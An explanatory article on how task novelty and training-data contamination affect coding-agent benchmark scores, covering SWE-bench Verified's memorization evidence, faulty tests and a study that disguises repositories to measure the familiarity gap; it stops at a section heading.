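# Task novelty and how it affects estimates of what AI agents can do

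## What makes a task new to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, run commands and act over many steps instead of answering once. Researchers estimate what agents can do by testing them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check on each result. Forecasters use the scores to judge which jobs agents could take over and when. That inference depends on the benchmark being like the job. But the model's training data may have included the benchmark tasks, or similar ones, while much of the job is new to it, and this difference is hard to see from outside.

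A bug fix in Django, a Python framework for building websites, is a simple case. Django's code is public, and programmers discuss it widely online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes among its examples a bug in Django's check on new usernames, which once accepted names ending in a line break. The check used a text pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of the text and the point just before a final line break. Django's developers replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

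Suppose a company has made the same mistake in its private billing code, in the check on invoice numbers. The repair is the same, but the agent knows less about the code. Its model was almost certainly trained on Django's code, documentation and forum threads, and possibly on the bug report itself, so the agent has a fair idea of which file to open. The model was not trained on anything about the billing system, so the agent has to find the check, learn what other code depends on it and work out how the company runs its tests. Success on the Django bug may or may not carry over to this task. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that most software engineers work on closed code that models will not know, so the difference matters for most software work.

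### How a benchmark poses such a task

The username bug is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of coding agents. Those tasks were drawn from SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 12 popular Python repositories. A repository is the folder of code, tests and history that makes up a software project. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the 2,294 cases where at least one test went from failing to passing.

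Each of these became an issue-resolution task. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests or the gold patch, which is the change the human developers made. The grader then runs the tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, along with older tests that should still pass. The agent fails the task if any of these tests fails. The pass rate is the share of tasks an agent solves with one attempt at each. An average SWE-bench repository has about 438,000 lines of code in 3,000 files, and an average gold patch touches 33 lines. Much of the work is therefore finding the code to change, and prior familiarity with the repository should help most with that.

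A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, called a scaffold, to supply tools, instructions and a step limit. The SWE-Agent scaffold, for example, gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that checks the code for errors, and a search command. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

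The model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its developers added nothing to its training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September. If that date is right, the training data cannot include a bug first reported in July. Jimenez and colleagues proposed refreshing their benchmark with issues reported after a model's cutoff. Stated cutoffs are only a rough guide, though. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past its stated cutoff, and recommends using the release date as the safe upper bound. Reliable knowledge can also end before the stated cutoff, by nearly a year for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025).

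### Four levels of novelty

It helps to say at what level a task is new. For example, a bug reported in Django last week is new to every current model, even though Django itself is familiar to them.

At the lowest level of novelty, only the instance is new. The training data included the setting but not this particular task or its solution. At the next level, the setting is new, because the repository, website or company system was absent from the training data. The billing code is new in this sense. At the third level, the kind of task is new, and the model has had little training on that sort of work in any setting. For example, an agent trained on many bug fixes might have to plan a billing system's move to another country's tax rules. Finally, the idea may be new, as in some open problems in mathematics, where the solution needs a step that nobody has written down.

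A task can be new at one of these levels and familiar at another. A new setting nearly always brings new instances, but a famous open problem can require an idea that exists nowhere in print, even though the model may have read the problem's statement thousands of times and know the field thoroughly. The billing bug is the reverse, because it needs a standard fix in an unfamiliar setting. It makes sense to consider these kinds of novelty separately. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats how well agents cope far from their training data and whether they can come up with new ideas as separate questions.

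The closest published parallel is the scheme for designing agent benchmarks in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024). The paper argues that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its test should differ from what its developers could practise on. For an agent with one fixed job, the test only needs to hold back some examples of that job. If conditions may change, the held-back examples should reflect the change. A test of general ability within a domain such as web browsing needs whole tasks that developers have not seen, and a test of fully general ability needs unseen domains. Only one of the eight benchmarks that the paper classed as testing general ability within a domain held back tasks or planned to. Even when carefully written, the usual coding and web benchmarks of that period could therefore provide little evidence about how agents would perform on new kinds of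 task.

### New to the model, the worker or the world

Whether a task is new depends on which model attempts it. A bug can be new to a model whose training data ends in 2024 but familiar to its successor, and a company's billing code would stop being new to a model if the company trained the model on it. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers usually have to infer familiarity from whether the task predates the end of the model's training data, what the model can recite, or how closely the task overlaps with public text.

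Whether a task is new to an AI agent does not depend on whether it is new to people. A programmer with ten years in a billing department finds its code routine and a new hire does not, but the code is equally unfamiliar to the model in either case. Django, by contrast, can be familiar to the model and new to a programmer. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen SWE-bench tasks. Some of them did not know the repositories and needed time to read the code, while the models under test had probably been trained on it. Comparisons of agents with people, including measures based on how long a task takes a person, can mix up these two kinds of unfamiliarity.

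Whether a task is new also depends on what the agent's developer has seen. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes situations that a system has not met from situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. An agent called STeP illustrates the difference. It led the ranking on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena with 35.8%, more than double the best baseline from the benchmark's own makers. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For instance, STeP reached a user's profile by adding a set ending to the web address. Because this familiarity with the tasks was built into the scaffold, a search of the model's training data would have missed it.

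Novelty of the task also differs from novelty of the output. An agent can write an original patch for an old Django bug, since the tests accept any change that works, and it can fix the new billing code with a repair that thousands of programmers have used. The two kinds of novelty coincide only when the task requires a new idea.

### The arithmetic of a novelty gap

Let w be the novelty share, the fraction of tasks in a benchmark or a job that are novel at some stated level. Let p_f be the agent's pass rate on familiar tasks and p_n its pass rate on novel ones. The familiar tasks make up a fraction 1 − w of the total, so the overall score is

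score = (1 − w) × p_f + w × p_n

which is the same as p_f − w × (p_f − p_n). The agent starts from its familiar pass rate and loses the difference between the two rates on every novel task. Now write this once for the benchmark, with share w_bench, and once for the job, with share w_job. Subtracting the job score from the benchmark score cancels the first term and leaves

overstatement = (w_job − w_bench) × (p_f − p_n)

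Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks and 40% of a job's tasks are novel, and an agent solves 80% of familiar tasks and 40% of novel ones. It scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 76%, on the benchmark and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 64%, on the job. The benchmark overstates performance by 12 points, which is the difference in the share of novel tasks (0.3) times the difference in success rates between familiar and novel tasks (0.4). The agent fails 36% of the job's tasks, 1.5 times its 24% failure rate on the benchmark.

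Novelty creates a gap between benchmark and job performance only when both factors are present. There is no gap if agents do equally well on novel and familiar tasks, or if the benchmark and the job have the same share of novel tasks, however badly the agent does on the novel ones. A benchmark made mostly of novel tasks would understate performance on a routine job. The size of the gap alone is not enough to tell which factor was large, because a 60-point difference in novelty share with a 20-point difference in pass rates gives the same 12 points.

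The formula is a special case of a standard one. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) describes both training and test data as weighted mixtures of any number of domains, so each of the four levels could have its own share and pass rate. In *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues (2020) distinguish changes in the proportions of known domains from the appearance of domains that were absent from training. Both problems matter for agents. Unseen settings may lower the pass rate on novel tasks, and the benchmark then gives a wrong forecast if the share of novel tasks is different on the job.

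The example depends on three assumptions. First, the familiar and novel tasks must be equally difficult, or difficulty explains part of the drop from 80% to 40%. Second, the grading must be correct on both. Third, the two pass rates must be the same on the job as on the benchmark, so that an agent that solves 40% of novel benchmark tasks also solves 40% of novel tasks on the job. The third assumption is perhaps the weakest, because "novel" covers everything from a Django bug from last week to an unproved theorem, and a job may contain a different mix of these than the benchmark does.

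### Why a difference in scores is not yet a novelty gap

The novelty gap is p_f − p_n for tasks of equal difficulty. Researchers usually have scores from two task sets, one older and public, the other newer or private, but these sets differ in many ways besides novelty.

Agents may also score lower on novel tasks because those tasks are harder. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) collected 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, some of them private, and reported that widely used models solved fewer than 45%. But its tasks were also chosen to be long. They might take a professional hours or days and often require changes to several files, whereas raters judged that around 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. The lower scores could reflect unfamiliar code, longer work or both. If the novel tasks in the worked example were also harder, so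 that the agent would have solved only 50% of them in familiar code, novelty would lower its success rate on them by 10 points instead of 40. The benchmark would still overstate the agent's success rate on the job by 12 points, but novelty would account for 3 of those points and difficulty for the other 9.

Matching tasks for difficulty takes some care. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) looks for difficulty in measurable features, such as the size of the repository and how scattered the required edits are, but notes that an agent may do better on repositories from its training data regardless of those features. OpenAI used human estimates of how long each task would take to examine why GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the cleaned-up Verified set in 2024. If the cleaning had only removed hard tasks, scores within each band of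 estimated working time would have stayed level. OpenAI found that they rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which suggests that the cleaning removed impossible tasks. Comparing new and familiar tasks within the same band would similarly help separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

Faulty grading can make an agent seem worse at novel tasks than it is. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a change to the code checker pylint, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The rate for the whole benchmark is lower, because the audit covered only tasks that had given o3 trouble. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*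 estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, is also broken. If the tests for 30% of the tasks in a novel set rejected every correct answer, an agent that truly solves 80% of both familiar and novel tasks would score 56% on that set, and the 24-point difference would look like an effect of novelty. Faulty tests can also inflate scores, since some SWE-Bench Pro tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass.

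Missing context is easy to mistake for novelty, particularly in private code. Suppose a team agreed on a format for invoice numbers in a meeting and never recorded it in the repository. An agent that needed the format would fail, but so would an excellent engineer from outside the team, and training on similar code would not have helped. An evaluator can test for missing context by supplying the fact and seeing whether the agent then succeeds.

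The interface also affects an agent's score. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset of SWE-bench, rose from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. For later models, The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that changing the scaffold shifts GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These differences are as large as the whole overstatement in the worked example. The effect of the interface is also hard to separate from that of novelty, because developers tune their models for particular scaffolds, and a tool may be awkward only because the model wasn't trained to use it.

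Image recognition models also seemed worse at generalising than they were, largely because of how a new test was built. Researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tried to match the new pictures to the old ones for quality. Accuracy fell by 11.7 points on the new set. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the fall to statistical bias in the matching. After they corrected for it, 3.6 points remained unexplained.

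A better comparison changes only how familiar a task is. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same bugs in familiar and disguised repositories. To check the disguise itself, they also applied it to tasks newer than the models, and pass rates did not change.

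## SWE-bench Verified and the evidence that models remembered it

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified because it thought the original SWE-bench made coding agents look weaker than they were. It used the benchmark to judge how far its models could act on their own, which it tracks as a risk, and scores that were too low could lead it to underestimate that risk. One faulty task came from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. But the hidden test passed only code that issued a deprecation warning with the exact wording the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read.

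OpenAI hired developers to rate 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, scoring from 0 to 3 how vague its description was and how unfair its tests were. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or if they found another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% of tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as it could that would take over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

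Developers soon began to report the score among their headline results at model launches, and companies consulted it when choosing coding tools, according to Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting it and asked other developers to stop too. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It found tests that rejected correct fixes, which lower the score, and models that could recite the answers, which may raise it. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Some developers kept using it, including Anthropic, which published a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

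### Well-known code and short fixes

When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. Most of the tasks also come from a few projects, which adds to the risk that familiarity inflates scores. Brand and Denain found that Django alone supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks. Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn together supply over 80%, while the five smallest projects supply about 8%. If familiarity with Django raised an agent's pass rate on Django tasks by 10 points, its overall score would rise by nearly 5. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so their fixes had been public for years before current models were trained.

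Most of the fixes are also small. The human raters estimated that an engineer who knows the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. The gold patches change 5 lines on average in the first group and 14 in the second. Another 8% of tasks would take one to four hours and change about 50 lines, and only three tasks would take longer. These estimates may be too low. Engineers at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tried four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

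Short fixes make memorization harder to detect. A model can easily memorize a five-line patch, but a competent programmer who has never seen it may also write the same five lines. Every test of recall on this benchmark has to account for this possibility.

### Naming the buggy file from the issue alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested recall by giving a model the project's name and the issue text, but no code or list of files, and asking for the path of the file to change. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch. An agent normally finds this file by searching the repository, so a model that names it without searching must either infer it from the issue or already know it.

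The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best, OpenAI's o3, named the right file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For comparison, they built 245 similar tasks from seven popular Python projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. They report accuracy of at most 53% on these, but their chart shows two models at 55% and 56%. They also tested the models on 200 SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set and 217 mostly newer issues from the SWE-bench projects.

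| Task set | o3 names the right file | The same, without path hints | Claude 4 Opus, 5-gram overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

The simplest alternative explanation is that the issue text identifies the faulty file. Bug reports often include error messages with file paths, or lines of code that import the faulty module. Liang and colleagues therefore rescored the models on only the issues where a simple filter found no path or import statement. That left 365 of the Verified tasks and 182 of those from other projects. Accuracy fell on both sets, but the gap between o3's accuracy on Verified and on the other projects grew slightly, from 21 points to 23, so explicit paths do not explain the difference.

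The filter misses subtler hints. The issue about Django usernames mentions a `UsernameValidator`, and anyone who knows Django's folder layout could guess that the code is in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. Some issues contain the fix itself. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found the solution in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches. Brand and Denain don't count this as a flaw in the benchmark, because real bug reports often suggest a fix. It does weaken a test of memory, since a model can copy a suggestion it has never seen before.

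General knowledge of the project is harder to rule out. A long-standing Django contributor could name many of these files without having read the particular bug report. Newer issues from the same projects help test this explanation, because a model that only knew the projects well should do about as well on them as on Verified. o3 scored 17 points lower on the newer issues than on Verified, and only another 4 points lower on projects outside SWE-bench. Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular tasks and are also biased towards the SWE-bench projects. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Two of the Claude models did slightly worse on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects than on issues from other projects, whereas a strong bias towards the SWE-bench projects would have made them do better.

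Even the 17-point drop has other possible causes. Developers move and rename files, so a model's knowledge of a project goes out of date. OpenAI's raters also selected the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess. That could account for some of the difference between Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks, whose fixes have been public for just as long. A wrong guess is also more likely in a repository with more files, and Liang and colleagues published no comparison of the other projects' size with that of the SWE-bench projects.

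### Rewriting a deleted function

Reproducing a whole function takes much more detailed knowledge than naming a file, which takes one guess. In their other main test, Liang and colleagues took the file that the human developers had repaired and removed every function that the gold patch changed. The model received the rest of the file, the issue and the names of the missing functions, but not their inputs or documentation, and it could not look at other files. It had one attempt to write the missing functions.

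The score is the 5-gram overlap. A 5-gram is five consecutive tokens, the word-like pieces in which language models read and write text. A function of 104 tokens contains 100 5-grams, and if 35 also occur in the developers' version, the overlap is 35%. There are many ways to write a working function, so a high overlap suggests that the model has seen the developers' version.

Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap on SWE-bench Verified, at 34.9%. No model exceeded 18.2% on newer issues or on any set from outside SWE-bench. Overlap on Verified varied a lot between models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached only 8.3%, and its o3-mini 3.6%. Yet o3-mini had named the right file for 68% of the same tasks, so a model can evidently identify where a bug is without being able to reproduce the code around it.

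Most of a repaired function is usually old code that the fix left unchanged, so a model can reproduce some of it just by knowing the project as it stood before the fix. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both the buggy and the repaired version. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the repaired version, by roughly 2 to 6 points of overlap. On newer issues, six of the eight models tested wrote code closer to the buggy version, even though the text of those issues also describes what the repaired code should do. The issue text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Verified result, which makes this comparison better evidence than raw overlap that the models had seen the fixes.

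Liang and colleagues also gave models only the lines just before each change, without the issue, and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, compared with 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.7% for o3-mini. The researchers ran no comparison on unseen code, so nobody knows how many such matches a good programmer would produce by following the style of the file. The increase from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus could reflect more memorization, better guessing or both.

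Chen and colleagues ran a similar probe with human judges before they disguised any repositories. They split each issue into pieces, from broad to specific, and showed a model one more piece each round. After each round, the judges looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet included. For every model, the judges found signs of leakage on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recall of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more informative because the 65% includes cases where the model only named an affected file, and general knowledge of the project can be enough for that.

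### OpenAI's memory probe

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model's reasoning. One Django task has hidden tests that use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was also an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check new behaviour. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1 and describes it in the release notes. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

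To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about each Verified task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details of the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could reword its instructions, change its approach after each reply and write the first words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, from none to strong. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might reveal them in its questions, another judge checked the strong cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

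The clearest example is the bug in Django's username check. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the old text pattern, the new one ending in `\Z`, and the exact line numbers of the change. The ID contains only the project's name and a pull request number, so knowing today's Django would not be enough. The model must have seen that number together with the change, either on the project's own pages or in a copy of the benchmark.

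The other two examples are weaker. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the exact condition that the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`. But it put the condition a few lines too early, and it could also have learned it from any later release of Django. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The fix deleted these lines, so they had been in Astropy's public code before the fix. The quotation proves that the model had seen Astropy's code and was familiar with the setting, but not that it had seen the solution.

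OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. The same probe found rarer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

The same audit found an error at least as large in the opposite direction. OpenAI used 64 runs of o3 to pick the 138 troublesome tasks, and at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each one. Another team checked any fault a reviewer reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

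In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a specific implementation detail. The pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation` is one of these. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, fixed three separate problems in a function that finds modular roots. The benchmark task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

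These 82 tasks would put the benchmark's error rate at 16.4% even if the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated a rate of 5 to 10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI looked at more tasks with more reviewers, so its figure probably deserves more weight, though the two teams may also have used different thresholds for counting a task as flawed.

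If all 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could honestly score above 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, just under that limit, but Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%. At that score the model fails about 30 tasks in a run, so even if every failure were on a faulty task, it would still pass about 51 of the 82. It may have guessed what the developers would have done, as a strong agent sometimes can, or it may have memorized what the tests check for, and the score alone doesn't show which.

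### How memory makes up for faulty tests

Memory helps most on tasks with faulty tests. An agent can work out what it needs for a sound task from the issue and the code, but a task like the one with `edit_only` also requires a name that appears in neither. Release notes or a remembered patch can supply that name. OpenAI reported evidence that models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass it because they had this kind of missing information.

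Suppose an agent can correctly repair 80% of the issues as described, and that the 82 faulty tasks are impossible to pass without knowing a detail missing from the description. With no memory of the benchmark, the agent solves 80% of the other 418 tasks and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 66.9%. If it remembers the missing detail in 31 of the faulty tasks, it can make the underlying repair in 80% of those, so it passes about 25 more tasks and scores 71.8%. Memory has raised the score by 5 points, but it is still 8 points below the 80% of issues the agent can repair as described.

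The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved don't show that it was unable to fix the bugs. It may have been able to fix them and also have known how the fixes would be graded. This knowledge does more harm when people compare models. Two agents with equal skill can score 66.9% and 71.8% because one trained on more Django release notes, and a newer model can seem to have improved when it has only trained on more text. The advantage of about 5 points would not carry over to a private billing system, where no agent would have release notes to help it.

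An agent can remember a repair that it could not have worked out, and its score may then exceed its ability. Recall probes cannot show whether this happened, because they test what a model knows, not whether it needed that knowledge to solve the task.

### From exposure to points

Press (2026), one of the creators of SWE-bench, rejects the claim that public data makes the benchmark invalid. He argues that models do not memorise answers, because they scored close to zero when the benchmark first appeared, although the fixes were already public. Those early scores do show that exposure to the fixes is not enough for a high score, since a model that can't reliably edit files gains little from having seen a patch. But they are weaker evidence about later models, which can act on what they recall and have had more chances to see the tasks.

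*LeakScale* (2026) separates whether a model saw a task from how much that exposure changed its score. An example can be in the training data without affecting the model's behaviour. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the reference patch, including its exact helper functions. The recall is evidence of exposure, but it may not have raised the score.

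The recall rate therefore doesn't measure how much memory raised a model's score. A model might recall the patch for 18% of the tasks. If it would have failed all of those tasks without its memory, recall adds 18 percentage points to its score. If it would have solved three quarters of them anyway, recall adds 4.5 points, and if it would have solved them all, recall adds nothing. Vaguer knowledge, such as which file to open first, could raise the score further on other tasks, but a count of recalled patches doesn't include that effect.

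Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the benchmark and everything written about it. Nobody outside the companies that build leading models can do this, so researchers remove suspicious tasks and score the models again on the rest. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that this lowers the scores of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 80% to about 71%. The relative loss was below 10% for tasks under an hour and above 20% for tasks of one to four hours. There are only about 42 of these longer tasks, so a few of them can noticeably change that figure.

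Anthropic had a model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that it came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent solver would produce. It then dropped a task for all models if any model's attempt looked memorised. At its reference setting, this removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which is 13.1 points on Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement. That is reasonable for the difference between the two models, but familiarity with the tasks that both models share raises both scores and cancels out of the comparison. Anthropic also notes that the newer model may have memorised some of the harder tasks that the older ones failed.

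Both methods change which tasks count, so the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than those removed. The model can also still use its knowledge of Django on every remaining task. An agent that copied nothing but knew exactly where to look would pass the filter and keep its advantage. To measure that advantage, an evaluator has to keep the bug the same and make the surrounding code unfamiliar.

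## The same bugs in disguised repositories

Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a tool that disguises the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. It keeps each bug and its hidden tests but changes the names, the order of the code and the wording of the issue. An agent that solved the original task by working from the issue and the code should still solve the disguised one, while an agent that relied on already knowing Django should do worse.

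Disguising a repository lets researchers compare the original and disguised versions of the same task, rather than different tasks from two benchmarks. Both versions have the same faulty tests, so those tests can't create a difference on their own. They may enlarge one, though, if they depend on details such as `edit_only`, which a model can't recall when it no longer recognises Django.

### How the disguise works

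One language model disguises the issue by rewording it, reordering the information and dropping details that don't affect the fix. Another model checks for missing essential information and restores it. A human engineer then reviews the result.

For renaming, the tool collects the project's own names for classes, functions, variables, files and folders, leaving out Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries. It splits each name into words and assigns each word a replacement. For example, Django uses an object called a `QuerySet` to fetch records from a database. The tool can replace Query with Ledger and Set with Suite, so the agent sees a `LedgerSuite`. Other Django names that contain Query then contain Ledger too, which preserves the connections between them.

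The files on disk keep their original names, and a tool translates between those and the invented names the agent sees. When the agent asks for a file by its invented name, the tool opens the real file and shows its contents with invented names in place of the originals. The mapping is reversible, so the tool can turn the agent's edits back into ordinary Django code and run the usual tests on them.

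The other two changes alter the files themselves. The tool shuffles functions, classes and methods within a file, except where Python needs one definition to come before another. A separate agent rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same and keeps the bug. To save compute, Chen and colleagues made these two changes only to code that the gold patch involves.

Reordering or rewriting code could accidentally fix the bug or break something else, so the researchers ran the tests on each altered version and kept it only if the tests for the bug still failed and the others still passed. They couldn't check the renaming this way because it leaves the files unchanged, so they restricted the translator to reversing substitutions that had come up during the agent's run. Human reviewers also compared 100 random tasks for each type of change with the originals and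 confirmed that they posed the same problem with equivalent information. Even with no faults in a sample of 100, up to about 3% of all tasks could be faulty. Reviewers may also miss translation errors that occur only when an agent runs an unusual command.

### What the disguise did to pass rates

Chen and colleagues ran four models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives the model a command line, and limited them to 250 actions per task. They made three versions of each disguise with different random choices and averaged the results. They ran Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage in their recall test.

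| Change | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT 5.1 | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 44.6% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Issue reworded | 46.8% | 44.6% | 70.8% | – |
| Names replaced | 40.4% | 37.2% | 66.8% | – |
| Definitions reordered | 43.4% | 43.0% | 72.0% | – |
| Nearby code rewritten | 44.6% | 43.4% | 70.0% | – |
| All four | 35.6% | 36.2% | 66.8% | 42.3% |

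The full disguise lowered every model's pass rate by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, GPT 5.1 and Gemini lost between 19% and 25% of their original successes, and DeepSeek lost 8%.

Renaming alone caused the whole drop for DeepSeek, nearly nine tenths of it for GPT 5.1 and over half for GPT-5.4-mini. Rewording the issue had almost no effect, so the models apparently didn't depend on recognising its exact text. The small effects of reordering and rewriting are harder to interpret, because those changes were made only to the code around the fix, while renaming covered the whole repository.

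Gemini had the largest drop in percentage points, but it was also tested on the tasks with the most leakage, so either the model or the tasks could be responsible. Running Gemini on the other 200 tasks would have helped show which. If the disguise works by hiding what the model remembers, the drop on those tasks should be smaller.

These drops are estimates of the novelty gap for unfamiliar settings, but they are accurate only if the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder in some other way.

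### More searching, same patch

One Django task shows where the extra effort goes. When a database field has a fixed list of choices, Django generates a method that returns the readable label for the stored value, such as `get_status_display()` for a field called `status`. According to the issue, if a programmer writes their own version of this method, Django overwrites it.

In the original repository, the agent searched Django's `db/models` folder for names of this form and found two files. It opened the one that defines fields and saw that Django installs the method without checking whether one already exists. The fix was to add that check. The run took 37 actions.

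In the disguised repository, the file was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries`, and the method's name had the form `render_status_label`. The agent listed the Python files and searched the source code and tests before it opened the right file. It then kept reading the surrounding code, tests and configuration, and set up a small example to reproduce the bug. It took 217 actions and submitted the same patch.

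The agent could therefore fix the bug without recognising Django, but it needed almost six times as many actions and came close to the limit of 250. With a limit of 200 it would have failed, and an evaluator looking only at pass rates might have concluded that it couldn't fix the bug.

On average, the full disguise increased the number of actions by 62% for GPT 5.1, 76% for GPT-5.4-mini, 81% for Gemini and 116% for DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues sorted the extra actions by type for two of the models, and found that 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 83.6% of DeepSeek's were exploration, which includes moving between folders, searching, reading files and running bits of code to see what they do. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, while DeepSeek ran code much more often. DeepSeek kept most of its pass rate, but it processed about 3.5 times as much input text per task.

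One would expect this if the models had known where to look. Liang and colleagues had already found that models could often name the faulty file from the issue alone. But agents also search more when code is harder to follow, whether or not they already knew the code.

In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made SWE-bench Verified repositories harder to follow. They routed imports through chains of four extra files, put lookalike files near the buggy one, and moved constants from the code into data files. The average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. A more confusing repository structure can thus make an agent score much lower and search much more, so Chen and colleagues needed to show that their disguise had not made the structure more confusing.

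### Whether the disguise makes tasks harder

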